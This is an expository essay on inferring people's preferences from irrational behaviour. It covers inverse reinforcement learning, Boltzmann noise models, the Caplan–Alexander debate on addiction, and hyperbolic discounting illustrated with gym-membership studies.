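# Inferring goals from irrational behaviour: how the assumed bias changes the inferred preference

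## How a goal is inferred from behaviour

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what the person does. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all built methods for it, and these methods share the difficulty that the same behaviour can fit different preferences. For example, a woman smokes every day and says she wants to quit. She may prefer smoking and talk of quitting only to reassure her worried family, or she may prefer not to smoke and fail each day to act on that preference. Both explanations fit her behaviour, but cheaper cigarettes would help her if she prefers smoking, whereas a shopkeeper who refuses to serve her might help if she is failing to quit.

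Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the example of a smoker to warn that a statistical model could predict her behaviour well and still fail to identify what she values. To infer what she wants from what she does, an observer must assume something about how she errs, and that assumption has to come from something other than her behaviour.

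A preference is what a person wants or values, though it is disputed whether choices, considered judgement or something else shows it. A reward function, written R, represents preferences formally by assigning a number to each action a person might take in each state she might be in, with higher numbers for what she wants more. A policy is a full description of what she does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner, written p, as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and all her mistakes. A model of error is an assumption about p that specifies how her behaviour departs from what would best serve her preferences.

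Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function compatible with a policy when the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that policy. For example, smoking every day is compatible with a competent planner and a high reward for smoking, but also with a planner that gives in to cravings and a low reward for smoking.

### Two versions of one inference

Economists were the first to study how to infer preferences from behaviour. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on choices alone, to free it "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Alan Isaac's lecture notes). The idea became known as revealed preference. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she bought.

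Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, describes a test based on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. The test takes a list of prices and purchases and determines whether maximising any utility function (an economist's reward function) within a budget could have produced it. It does this by checking for cycles. Suppose a shopper buys the tea basket on a day when the coffee basket would have cost less, and later buys the coffee basket on a day when the tea basket would have cost less. Her purchases imply that she prefers each basket to the other, so no utility function fits. If the list contains no such cycle, the theorem gives a family of utility functions that fit. The family fixes an order among baskets but no scale, since any increasing transformation of a fitting function also fits.

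Passing the test shows only that a person's choices are consistent. A smoker who buys a pack a day, and somewhat fewer when the price rises, can pass while wishing she did not smoke. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) therefore distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make someone's choices rational, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. In one of their examples, the same low savings rate could come from a household that cares little about the future and forecasts its later health costs accurately, or from one that cares a good deal about the future but underestimates those costs.

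In computer science, inferring a goal from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998: given the policy, find the reward function. He and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but even then, many reward functions can explain the same policy. For example, a reward function that gives every action the same reward makes all policies optimal. To choose among the candidates, they used a rule of thumb that favours the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

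*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes revealed preference as "similar in spirit" to inverse reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy points out that the economist's method first checks whether the behaviour is consistent with maximisation at all, and that it lets the observer probe, for instance by changing prices, whereas classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes optimality and relies on observation alone. But in their classical forms both methods fix the planner in advance as a perfect maximiser and then solve for the reward, so neither can represent a mistake.

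### Allowing for random error

People plainly do make mistakes, and most later work in machine learning lets some in. The standard planner is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person chooses better options more often but not always. For a choice between two options, A and B, the formula is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

where P(A) is the probability of choosing A and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. As β grows, the person picks the better option almost without fail. In between, she often gets close calls wrong and seldom gets lopsided ones wrong, which is a reasonable first picture of a fallible chooser.

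Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls Boltzmann rationality the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning and traces its derivation to Luce's 1959 work. Luce assumed that the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method by which developers train chatbots on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, uses the same model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that standard practice in this method treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the raters.

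To infer a preference, the observer runs the formula backwards:

R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) × ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A)))

The choices determine only the product of the difference in reward and β, the parameter for how reliably the person chooses the higher-reward option. Someone who picks A most of the time may strongly prefer A but choose carelessly, or slightly prefer A and choose carefully. Setting β = 1 amounts to choosing a unit for reward, and doesn't change which option is inferred to have the higher reward.

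### The same choices, opposite goals

Suppose someone picks A over B 80% of the time, and β = 1. If her errors are only random, then R(A) − R(B) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so she prefers A.

Now change the model of error. Suppose that a share q of her choices are automatic slips to A: her hand goes to the usual shelf before she has thought about it. In the remaining choices she deliberates, with Boltzmann errors as before, and picks A with probability s. The observed 80% is then a mixture,

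0.8 = q + (1 − q)s, so that s = (0.8 − q) / (1 − q).

Only the deliberate choices carry information about what she wants, so s takes the place of 0.8 in the backwards formula.

| Share of slips to A (q) | Chance of A when she deliberates (s) | R(A) − R(B) | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.41 | A, weakly |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | neither |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | −0.69 | B |

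Every row reproduces the 80% exactly, but the inferred preference in the last row is the reverse of that in the first. As Pitis notes, with only two options any increasing function of the reward difference satisfies Luce's condition, so the value 1.39 is partly an artefact of the curve. The change of sign depends less on the curve, because any curve that gives two equally rewarding options a 50% chance each puts the change at q = 0.6.

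The inferred preference depends heavily on which option the errors favour. If the slips were to B instead, and made up 10% of choices, the deliberate choices would favour A by 8 to 1 and the inferred difference would rise to 2.08. If the slips fell evenly on both options, the inferred preference for A would also rise, however many slips there were. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which fits such mixtures to the choices of AI systems, includes evenly distributed lapses of this kind, which can never reverse an inferred preference between two options. The same model also includes a bias towards repeating the previous action. Because this bias favours one option over the other, it can reverse the inferred preference.

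A default can also reverse the inferred preference. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models people's comparisons of chatbot answers as the sum of the real difference in reward, scaled by how much attention the rater pays, and a pull towards one answer because of its position, format or salience. With full attention and a pull of 2 towards A, the constructed 80% choice rate for A gives a reward difference of −0.61, which again means B is preferred. Under the Boltzmann formula, an even split implies indifference, but raters may split evenly over two answers of very different quality if the difference is hard to spot.

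Real defaults can be this strong. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed how employees entered the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after joining the firm. When the company enrolled them unless they opted out, between 86% and 96% were. Although these figures describe a workforce rather than one person's choices, an observer who allowed only for random error would conclude that most employees preferred to stay out under the old rule and that nearly all preferred to be in under the new one. It is far more plausible that many of them made no active choice under either rule.

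It can also be hard to tell whether a movement is a slip. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, imagine a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex. Whether an observer can infer anything about the pilot's values from the blow depends on the mental process that came before it, which no recording of behaviour contains. Software that sorts video into actions still relies on an assumption about whether such movements count as slips.

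### Weighing planners and rewards together

An observer who does not know the planner can try to infer it along with the reward. The observer lists candidate pairs, gives each a prior probability (how plausible it seemed beforehand), and reweights it by how well it predicts the behaviour:

P(p, R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | p, R) × P(p, R)

In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) frame the problem in similar Bayesian terms, using a joint probability distribution over the agent's preferences and policy. They report recovering preferences accurately even when the agent's behaviour served those preferences badly. Such recovery depends on the observer's model allowing for the errors the agent actually makes.

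In the constructed example, the reweighting leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose the observer watches 100 choices and counts 80 for A. Every row of the table gives that record the same probability, so an observer who initially thought no slips was three times as likely as 70% slips still thinks so afterwards. Another thousand choices of the same kind would not change this. The problem extends beyond this example, since Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even complete knowledge of a person's policy does not single out one pair.

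Joint inference is useful when the candidate planners predict different behaviour. Evans and colleagues built a small grid of streets with restaurants and had their program consider both planners that give in to nearby temptations and planners that do not. In one test, the program received three trips by the same person. Two ended at a donut shop, and the third took a detour that avoided the donuts and ended at a vegetarian café. Counting meals suggests that the person prefers the donut shop. Assuming a planner with only random error leads to the same conclusion and requires treating the detour as noise. When the program also considered planners that give in to temptation, it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café.

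That figure favours one conclusion only slightly. It also depends on the priors, and rises if the observer starts out thinking that very noisy choice is unlikely. Of 50 people who judged the same three trips, 54% (±7 points) favoured the café, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. The test does show that a sensible observer need not infer that someone wants the option she chose most often. The detour was informative because only some of the planners could explain it.

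### Predicting and acting

A system that only forecasts behaviour often doesn't need to identify the right row of the table. Every row predicts that A is chosen four times in five, so a shop deciding how much of A to stock can use any of them. Judging models by forecast accuracy may even favour one with the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks is right 99% of the time, and one that has her goal roughly right, with a few details wrong, can easily be less accurate.

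The rows lead to different predictions once a system acts. Suppose an assistant adds a confirmation step that stops every automatic slip. If the person was making no slips, she will still choose A 80% of the time, but if 70% of her choices were slips, she will choose A only a third of the time. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from economics. Predicting the effect of a new tax on financial transactions requires knowing what investors want from trading, not just how they trade now.

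The assistant also needs a goal, and the table gives two opposite ones. An assistant that does the smoker's weekly shopping should buy cigarettes if she prefers smoking, but leaving them out may be the most useful thing it can do if she is trying to quit and failing. Predicting accurately how much she smokes will not help it choose between the two.

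## Explaining odd behaviour with no error at all

Some economists explain behaviour that looks irrational without assuming any error. They assume that people always pick the best available option, and they attribute anything that seems odd to the person's circumstances or unusual wants. On this view, a man who lost his job and his marriage through drinking got what he most wanted from the options he had.

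### Fixed tastes and changing prices

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), looked to people's circumstances to explain their behaviour. Callahan (2001), in a critical essay with the same title, quotes their central claim: "Tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people." If two people behave differently, or one person's behaviour changes, the economist must find a difference in prices, income or some other condition, which can lie inside the person. For example, a woman who goes to the opera more each year may have learned to follow it, so she gets more from each visit though her tastes are the same.

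Under the rule, economists can't explain each act by inventing a taste for it, since an explanation like "he drinks more because he likes drink more" could be given for any behaviour. But when they find no change in prices or income, they can still suppose that something unobserved has changed. The journal's editor wrote to Stigler and Becker that their sections on addiction, habits and fads did not appear to yield refutable hypotheses. The theory of rational addiction nonetheless grew out of this work.

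### Caplan's argument

The economist Bryan Caplan also assumes a planner that makes no errors, but he lets tastes differ enormously. *The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006) builds on the work of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth. Szasz accepted that some people behave abnormally, but held that diagnosing them means passing an ethical judgement on them. Caplan restates this in terms of consumer theory, which explains what people do by their budget constraint (what they are able to have or do) and their preferences among the options it leaves.

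Caplan argues that physical illness tightens the constraint on what a person can do. Someone with flu who divides the day between walking and resting can't cover as many miles as before, and someone with paralysed legs can't walk at all. Heavy drinking doesn't obviously remove any option in this way. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic criteria for substance abuse include neglecting work or family, taking physical risks and getting into repeated legal trouble. Caplan reads each criterion as describing someone who wants alcohol or drugs enough to make large sacrifices for them. None of the criteria involves inconsistent choices, so a heavy drinker could pass the consistency test that economists apply to shoppers. Caplan calls such preferences extreme, meaning that few people share or condone them and that they have large consequences for a person's life.

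For unclear cases Caplan proposes what he calls the gun-to-the-head test: "Can we change a person's behavior purely by changing his incentives?" If pointing a gun at an alcoholic makes him stop drinking, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. No threat will bring a person's heartbeat down to ten beats a minute, so a normal pulse is a constraint. Caplan adds that a threat can also fail because the person would rather die than give something up.

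Real incentives are milder, but Caplan thinks they support his view. He cites research finding that users of hard drugs buy less when the price goes up. He also describes psychiatric wards that paid patients in tokens, which they could exchange for snacks, magazines or permission to walk in the grounds. Patients on these wards kept themselves cleaner, made fewer threats and talked less about their delusions. As for alcoholics who say they want to stop, he points out that expressing regret is a good way to avoid punishment and blame.

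He concludes that a psychiatric diagnosis usually says what a person ought to want. His example is the association's 1973 vote to stop classing homosexuality as a mental illness, which followed no new scientific finding. He argues that unwanted treatment therefore harms the patient, even if it benefits the family. He makes an exception for genuine hallucinations, which he accepts are more like blindness than a preference. He allows few exceptions for alcoholism. In a 2018 Econlib post, he guessed that perhaps 95% of alcoholics simply value drink more than family.

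### Where ability ends and preference begins

Scott Alexander (2015), a psychiatrist and blogger, attacks the distinction between constraint and preference in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*. He compares two people who are both missing work, failing to concentrate and lying in bed. Alice has depression and attention deficit disorder, while Bob is a hard-driving executive with flu. Because they behave the same way this week, Alexander suspects that Caplan sorts them by what he assumes about the causes.

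In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan answers that flu makes him want to lift weights less and also lowers the maximum he can lift. Only the lower maximum is a constraint, and his test identifies it.

Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, replies that people with flu mind feeling too ill to do things, not the limit on how much they can lift. He then gives cases in which the test misclassifies a physical illness as a preference. Shingles once made him itch so badly that he scratched himself in an embarrassing way, but he would have sat on his hands at gunpoint, so by the test his shingles was a preference for scratching. A person with a migraine who lies in a dark room would go to a loud party if someone threatened to shoot her, so by the test her migraine is a preference for the dark.

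Caplan might accept that description and say that the sufferer does prefer the dark, given how her head feels. But then the interesting part of the explanation is how her head feels. Alexander's third reply, *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, argues that people with and without migraines equally want to avoid terrible pain, but only those with migraines have to avoid bright light to do so. This explanation is close to Stigler and Becker's own method, since it keeps tastes the same and varies a condition inside the person. It explains the behaviour without an error or an odd preference. Caplan can hardly object to an appeal to feelings, since in *Mental Illness and Behaviorism* he rejects the charge that he looks only at behaviour.

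Alexander also argues that ability declines gradually. He imagines a demon who threatens to kill a tired runner unless he goes a little further. The runner manages 7.1 km and collapses before 7.2. It seems strange to say that running 7.1 km was a matter of preference and running 7.2 km was a matter of ability, when the same exhaustion made both hard. Caplan responds to blurred cases in general by saying that he acknowledged them in 2006 and that there are few of them. This is a fair reply to the runner example, because a blurred line can still separate clear cases, but it doesn't help with the migraine, which is a clear case.

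### Whether to believe people who say they want to stop

Alexander's other main evidence is what people do about their own conditions. By his account, about 95% of people who see a psychiatrist outside hospital go by choice. He describes an alcoholic who gives up drink, attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, binges on one terrible day and then attempts suicide out of shame. It would make little sense for this man to go to such lengths if his regret were a performance to avoid blame.

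Caplan replies that people often say "I can't" when they mean "I don't want to", for example when turning down a party invitation, and that they needn't feel they are lying. He adds that inner conflict doesn't prove illness, since Judas felt remorse after betraying Jesus and nobody concludes that he was sick. In making this comparison, Caplan grants that the drinker's remorse may be real. That matters more to an observer inferring what the drinker wants than whether "disease" is the right word.

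Caplan had already gone further in a 2019 Econlib post, where he bets that many alcoholics would press a button that removed their craving. He says they have a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, but still prefer to drink given the craving. Alexander accepts this picture but calls the wants that people endorse "goals" and those they would rather be without "urges". He imagines a machine that beams into Caplan's head an urge to slap himself in the face, so strong that he never manages to resist it. Caplan loses his job and friends, and takes no pleasure in the slapping. Most people would want to help him destroy the machine, even though a gun to his head might have stopped the slapping.

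By this stage the two men largely agree that the drinker craves alcohol, wishes he didn't, and would stop drinking if the incentive were strong enough. They disagree about whether the craving belongs in the reward function or in the planner.

### What a response to incentives shows

In one of Alexander's examples, a man's wish to work hard and look after his family has a strength of 100 and his urge to drink has a strength of 200, so he drinks. The 200 could measure how much he values drinking, or it could be only the force of an urge to do something that is worth nothing to him. The table below shows how well he does in each case when a helper intervenes, assuming that money is equally valuable to him either way and ignoring any discomfort in resisting.

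| What the helper does | What the man does | Value to him if he prefers drinking | Value to him if drinking is an urge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Drinks | 200 | 0 |
| Charges him 110 if he drinks | Stays sober | 100 | 100 |
| Pays him 110 if he stays sober | Stays sober | 210 | 210 |
| Gives him 110 with no conditions | Drinks | 310 | 110 |

Both assumptions predict the same behaviour in every row. The charge stops him drinking in both cases, but it leaves him 100 worse off if he prefers drinking and 100 better off if he has an urge. Someone who watched only his response to the charge could work out how strong an incentive it takes to stop him, but not whether stopping him did him any good.

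Caplan's test shows that if the man stops when the price changes, "I can't stop" was not literally true at that moment. But Caplan also infers that the man preferred to drink, and this follows only if the man's planner makes no errors, which is the point in dispute.

Suppose a man has a tic that he can hold back for a few minutes, with growing discomfort. He holds it back in a job interview and lets it go at home. His behaviour responds to incentives, and Caplan's reading is useful to him in one respect. Given the discomfort, letting the tic go may really be his best option, and a helper who fined him for it would only hurt him. Likewise, once the drinker's pain from resisting the urge outweighs the 100 he gains from sobriety, the charge harms him on either assumption. But the man with the tic wants relief, and a helper who inferred that he likes the movement would see no reason to treat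 the discomfort that causes it.

Suppose a woman who washes her hands fifty times a day pays £1,000 for therapy to be rid of the compulsion. Alexander describes patients like her, who don't enjoy washing or think it reasonable. Paying is a choice too, so anyone who infers preferences from choices has to count it. It rules out the simple explanation that she likes washing more than the things she gives up for it. It is still consistent with her making no errors, because a perfect maximiser who found the craving unpleasant might wash to relieve it today and pay to end it for good. Caplan doesn't object to her getting therapy. He asks Alexander how he would react to a patient who said, "I've gotten tired of my self-destructive preferences, please help me". A helper would learn more from her payment than from the gun, but still couldn't tell whether each wash was a mistake.

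How long the incentive lasts also matters. Caplan argues on Econlib that the symptoms of mental illness, unlike those of diabetes, can respond to incentives at once, because a husband can stop drinking the moment his wife threatens divorce. One reader, who said she had worked in a psychiatric hospital, described a depressed patient who wanted to leave. The doctor promised to sign the release once the patient could have a conversation without crying, which took several more days. Another reader observed that Caplan could perhaps run a mile in eight minutes to save his children, but not six hundred miles at that pace. These are a single anecdote and an analogy, but they show a gap in the test, since refusing a drink at gunpoint for one evening doesn't show that a man could refuse for ten years.

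### Paying people to stay off drugs

Caplan relies on contingency management, a treatment in which patients receive vouchers or prizes for negative drug tests. It comes close to a mild, practical version of his own test. Citing a 1999 article by Stephen Higgins and Nancy Petry, he writes that a large share of people who drink or take drugs heavily will stop abruptly if someone pays them a moderate price. He gives no percentage, no size of payment and no comparison with patients who had the same treatment without payment, so we can't tell from his claim how much the vouchers add. If he is roughly right, though, many heavy users can stop, at least for a while.

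Caplan takes this as evidence that they were able to get sober and had been choosing not to. Alexander's model predicts the same result. Later in his example, medication has cut the drinker's urge to 180, while therapy, new sober friends and a warning from his boss have raised the strength of sobriety to 150. The man then gives $20,000 to Beeminder, a company that will return it only if he stays sober for a year, and reads about ways of rethinking choices over time. Alexander counts each of these as another 20 for sobriety, bringing it to 190, and the man stops drinking. A payment can be enough to change the outcome because the patient's own goals already strongly favour sobriety. A relapse when the payments end wouldn't distinguish the two accounts either, since both predict it.

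The moderate value of the vouchers is also awkward for Caplan. If a man makes no errors and gives up drink for some vouchers, then drinking was worth less to him than the vouchers. It is hard to see how he could also have valued drinking above his career and his marriage. Caplan could reply that giving up drink for a few weeks is a smaller sacrifice than giving it up for life, or that the vouchers are certain and immediate, while a divorce is uncertain and some way off. The second reply may well be true, but a man who stops for a voucher today and not for his marriage next year looks short-sighted, and an observer then has to ask whether short-sightedness is a taste or a mistake.

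Joining a voucher scheme isn't strong evidence of wanting to quit, since almost anyone would accept the vouchers. Handing $20,000 to Beeminder is much better evidence, because a man who simply preferred drinking would have no reason to do it. Caplan replies that few people make such commitments. He writes that if these inner conflicts mattered much in practice, stickK.com, a website for making such commitments, would be a technology giant. But people who expect to fail also expect to lose their money, so they may not sign up even if they very much want to quit.

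### One patient and two helpers

Suppose a man stopped drinking while he received vouchers and started again when they ended. A helper who follows Caplan would make him bear the costs his drinking imposes on other people. She might also encourage his family to offer him something for staying sober. If nothing they were willing to offer was enough, she would conclude that he values drinking more than they value his sobriety. She wouldn't press treatment on him, but she could suggest better ways of coping and wouldn't object if he asked for therapy.

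A helper who follows Alexander would start from the man's goals. If he says he wants to stop, she would offer him naltrexone, a drug that weakens the urge to drink, and help him find sober friends and set up a deposit he would lose by drinking. She would treat a relapse as a setback, not as evidence about what he wants. If he says he is drinking himself to death and wants to be left alone, Alexander would grant that this is rational in some sense, given how bad the man's other problems may be. But Alexander would still expect many such drinkers to accept a healthier way of coping if it worked as well as alcohol.

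So the two helpers treat a patient who asks for help in much the same way. They differ when a patient gives mixed signals or none, and in those cases Alexander's approach has its own danger. Caplan bets that most gay people in the intolerant world of 1960 would have pressed a button to become straight. Alexander concedes that a gay man in a strict religious community may have desires he doesn't endorse, and that the distinction Alexander draws between goals and urges can't by itself settle which conditions to call diseases. A man may reject his own desires because the people around him are cruel about them, so a helper who always sided with the wish to be rid of a desire would sometimes be siding with those people.

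The patient may also change his mind within a day. In *Scott Alexander on human decision-making*, Kling describes a drinker who wakes with a hangover and resolves never to get drunk again, but once he is out with friends wants another drink more than he wants to keep the resolution. Kling asks whether other people should nudge him into treatment, or do more than nudge, and sees no simple answer. A helper who asked the man what he wanted would get opposite instructions at breakfast and at the bar.

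## Short-sighted choices and changing plans

Kling's drinker, who wants opposite things at breakfast and at the bar, may have the same tastes all day. At breakfast, the next drink and the hangover are both hours away, but at the bar the drink is in front of him and only the hangover is distant. If he gives extra weight to whatever is near, his plans will change even though nothing else about him does.

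Short-sightedness takes several forms, and only some of them make people abandon their plans. An observer who assumes the wrong form can conclude that a person has no interest in something she badly wants.

### Three ways to neglect the future

A discount function, written d(t), is the weight a person gives to a reward that is t steps away, with d(0) = 1 for a reward now. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider three. Exponential discounting applies the same factor γ, between 0 and 1, at every step:

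d(t) = γ^t

Someone with γ = 0.5 is very impatient, since each day's wait halves what a reward is worth to her. But she doesn't change her mind as the rewards get closer. She prefers 10 today to 15 tomorrow, and she also prefers 10 in ten days to 15 in eleven, because the ten extra days shrink both rewards in the same proportion.

Under hyperbolic discounting the weight falls quickly at first and then levels off:

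d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where k sets the steepness. With k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A person with these weights also takes 10 today over 15 tomorrow, which is worth only 7.5 to her now. Ten days ahead, though, she prefers the 15, because 15/12 = 1.25 is more than 10/11 ≈ 0.91. When the tenth day arrives she changes her mind and takes the 10.

In the third case, bounded planning, a person gives full weight to everything up to n steps away and none to anything later:

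d(t) = 1 if t ≤ n, and 0 otherwise

A short-sighted planner's preferences can also reverse when an outcome comes within the period she considers. Suppose a student who looks only one day ahead has an exam in two days. Today she sees no point in planning to revise tomorrow, because she doesn't take the exam into account. Tomorrow, when the exam is one day away, she will think revising is worthwhile.

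The exponential is the only discount function that never produces a reversal. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, derived this result by asking when a person who keeps reconsidering a spending plan will stick to it. If she discounts at a constant rate, she gives 1957 the same weight relative to 1958 whether she is deciding in 1956 or in 1957, so she divides her money between those two years the same way both times. With any other discount function, the relative weight can change as the years approach.

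The result assumes that discounting depends on how far off a date is, not on which date it is. Strotz illustrates the difference with champagne on 26 September. If he wants it more on that day because it is his birthday, the weight he gives it stays the same as the day approaches, whereas the weight rises if he wants it more because the day is close. An observer who sees someone buy champagne on one date can't tell which reason applies.

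Economists often use a simpler version of hyperbolic discounting that *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces to David Laibson. It adds present bias to exponential discounting with discount factor γ by multiplying all future payoffs by an extra factor b, below 1, giving weights of 1, bγ, bγ² and so on. All the inconsistency comes from the extra drop in weight between now and the next step.

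Most methods for inferring preferences do not model reversals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the economic and machine-learning methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. The standard framework in both fields assumes a rational chooser with a constant discount factor, but Skalse and Abate cite a long line of behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting fits people's behaviour better. An observer using the standard framework has to explain a reversal as noise, new information or a change in what the person wants.

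### The gym example

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a woman deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1. Once she has it, she can exercise, which has a reward of −16, and one step later enjoy the benefits, which have a reward of +30. Instead of buying the membership or exercising, she can go home for a reward of 0. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1.

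From the start, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1

which beats going home. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so the rest of the plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and going home is better.

Her discount function doesn't determine how she responds to this. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of planner. A resolute person sticks to the preferences she had at the start, so she joins and exercises. A naive person makes the best plan she can at each step and assumes she will follow it, so she joins, then reconsiders and goes home, losing 1 and gaining nothing. A sophisticated person foresees that if she joined she would go home, losing 1 without exercising, so she never joins.

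With exponential discounting, the three planners behave identically. A patient woman joins and exercises, and one with γ below about 0.59 doesn't join. No value of γ makes her join and then skip, so an observer who sees her do this has to assume a different discount function or some other mistake or surprise.

Resolute behaviour can also look like noise. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person chooses between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one step later. If she starts at that choice, she takes the 2, since 3/2 is less than 2. If she reaches it two steps into a plan and keeps the discount weights she had at the beginning, she waits for the 3, since 3/4 is more than 2/3. Resolute planning may therefore need a policy that depends on elapsed time, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) criticises an earlier attempt to build hyperbolic discounting into reinforcement learning for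 overlooking this. An observer who records only situations and choices would see her choose differently in the same situation and attribute the difference to random error.

### The woman who never joins

Someone who doesn't go to the gym might be indifferent to exercise, or she might want to exercise but expect to quit. She would need different help in each case, but we can't tell which is true just from seeing that she doesn't go. Steep discounting or a short planning horizon can also keep her away.

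Two small changes to the example show some of the differences. In the first, her employer enrols her at no cost, so she starts as a member. In the second, she has to join for herself, but the club charges members 2 if they skip the exercise. The indifferent woman now gets 0 instead of 30 from having exercised, and the other rewards stay the same.

| Why she never joins | What she does if her employer enrols her | What she does if the club charges for skipping |
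|---|---|---|
| She gets nothing from exercise | Goes home | Doesn't join |
| She discounts steeply but consistently (γ = 0.5) | Goes home | Doesn't join |
| She looks only one step ahead | Exercises | Doesn't join |
| She discounts hyperbolically and foresees quitting | Goes home | Joins and exercises |

The charge works for the sophisticated woman because it gives skipping a value of −2, which is worse than the −1 of exercising. She can now trust herself to go, so the whole plan is worth 1 to her again, and she never pays the charge. Strotz calls this precommitment, and opens his paper with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. His alternative is to choose the best plan among those one will carry out. The sophisticated woman does this when the club offers no such charge, and she then behaves like someone who doesn't care about exercise.

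Foresight therefore doesn't remove the effects of present bias. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* similarly reports that sophisticated people with present bias save less than exponential discounters. An observer who assumed exponential discounting might infer from their low savings that they cared little about retirement.

The indifferent woman and the steep discounter behave identically in both tests, though the steep discounter would get 30 from having exercised and the indifferent woman would get nothing. Neither ever thinks exercising is worth the effort. If impatience is part of what a person wants, a helper should leave both women alone, but if a discount factor of 0.5 is a mistake, the steep discounter is missing out on something good for her.

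### Members who pay and stay at home

Naive planning should also lead people to pay for gyms they don't use, which is easier to observe. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) tested this in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, using records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over about three years from April 1997. Staff swiped each member's card at every visit, so the records show daily attendance as well as payments.

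Two of the clubs offered a monthly contract at $70 to $85, which continued until the member cancelled, and an annual contract for the price of ten months, which lapsed unless the member renewed it. People could also buy ten visits for $100. Over the first six months, 866 members who paid the full monthly price made an average of 4.36 visits a month, at an average cost of $17.27 a visit. Eighty per cent of them would have paid less with ten-visit passes. Over a whole membership, they spent an average of $1,423 and could have saved $614.

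Monthly members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and the end of the contract, which cost them $187, and a fifth of them let at least four months pass. Monthly members pay extra for the right to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for overpayment, because the estimate is imprecise among full-price members alone, and in the whole sample the difference after about two years is too small to distinguish from zero.

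If an observer saw only the contracts and assumed that members predicted their own attendance correctly, she would conclude that they went at least twice a week. DellaVigna and Malmendier warn economists who infer preferences from contracts about this error. They also asked 48 people in a shopping mall how often they expected to visit their health club in the following month. The average answer was 9.5 visits, more than double the 4.17 that members in the records averaged. This is only suggestive, because the respondents weren't the members in the records. But the flat fee would be a good deal for someone who went nine or ten times a month.

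DellaVigna and Malmendier consider nine explanations. The table lists their main objection to each, and adds what a helper who accepted that explanation should do for a member who pays but rarely goes.

| Explanation | Main objection | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| She dislikes unpredictable bills | The sums are too small for this to matter much | Neither; the flat fee suits her |
| Paying per visit is a nuisance | The pass takes a few minutes to buy | Cancelling, if buying passes becomes easier |
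| She likes being a member | She should then like the annual contract at least as much | Neither |
| Her enthusiasm has faded | She was overpaying from the start | Cancelling |
| She forgets to cancel | Forgetting doesn't explain the early overpayment | Cancelling, with a reminder |
| She has present bias and knows it | She would cancel within days, not months | Attending |
| She has present bias and is naive about it | None; it fits all the findings | Attending or cancelling |
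| She misjudges the costs and benefits of going | She must also misjudge how readily she will cancel | Usually cancelling |
| Staff talked her into it | Pressure doesn't explain the forecasts of attendance | Cancelling |

The sophisticated explanation implies the strongest preference for exercise. A member who knows she will be tempted to skip may choose the flat fee because it makes each further visit free. A ten-visit pass would save her money, but each visit would cost her $10, and she would lose the commitment she paid for.

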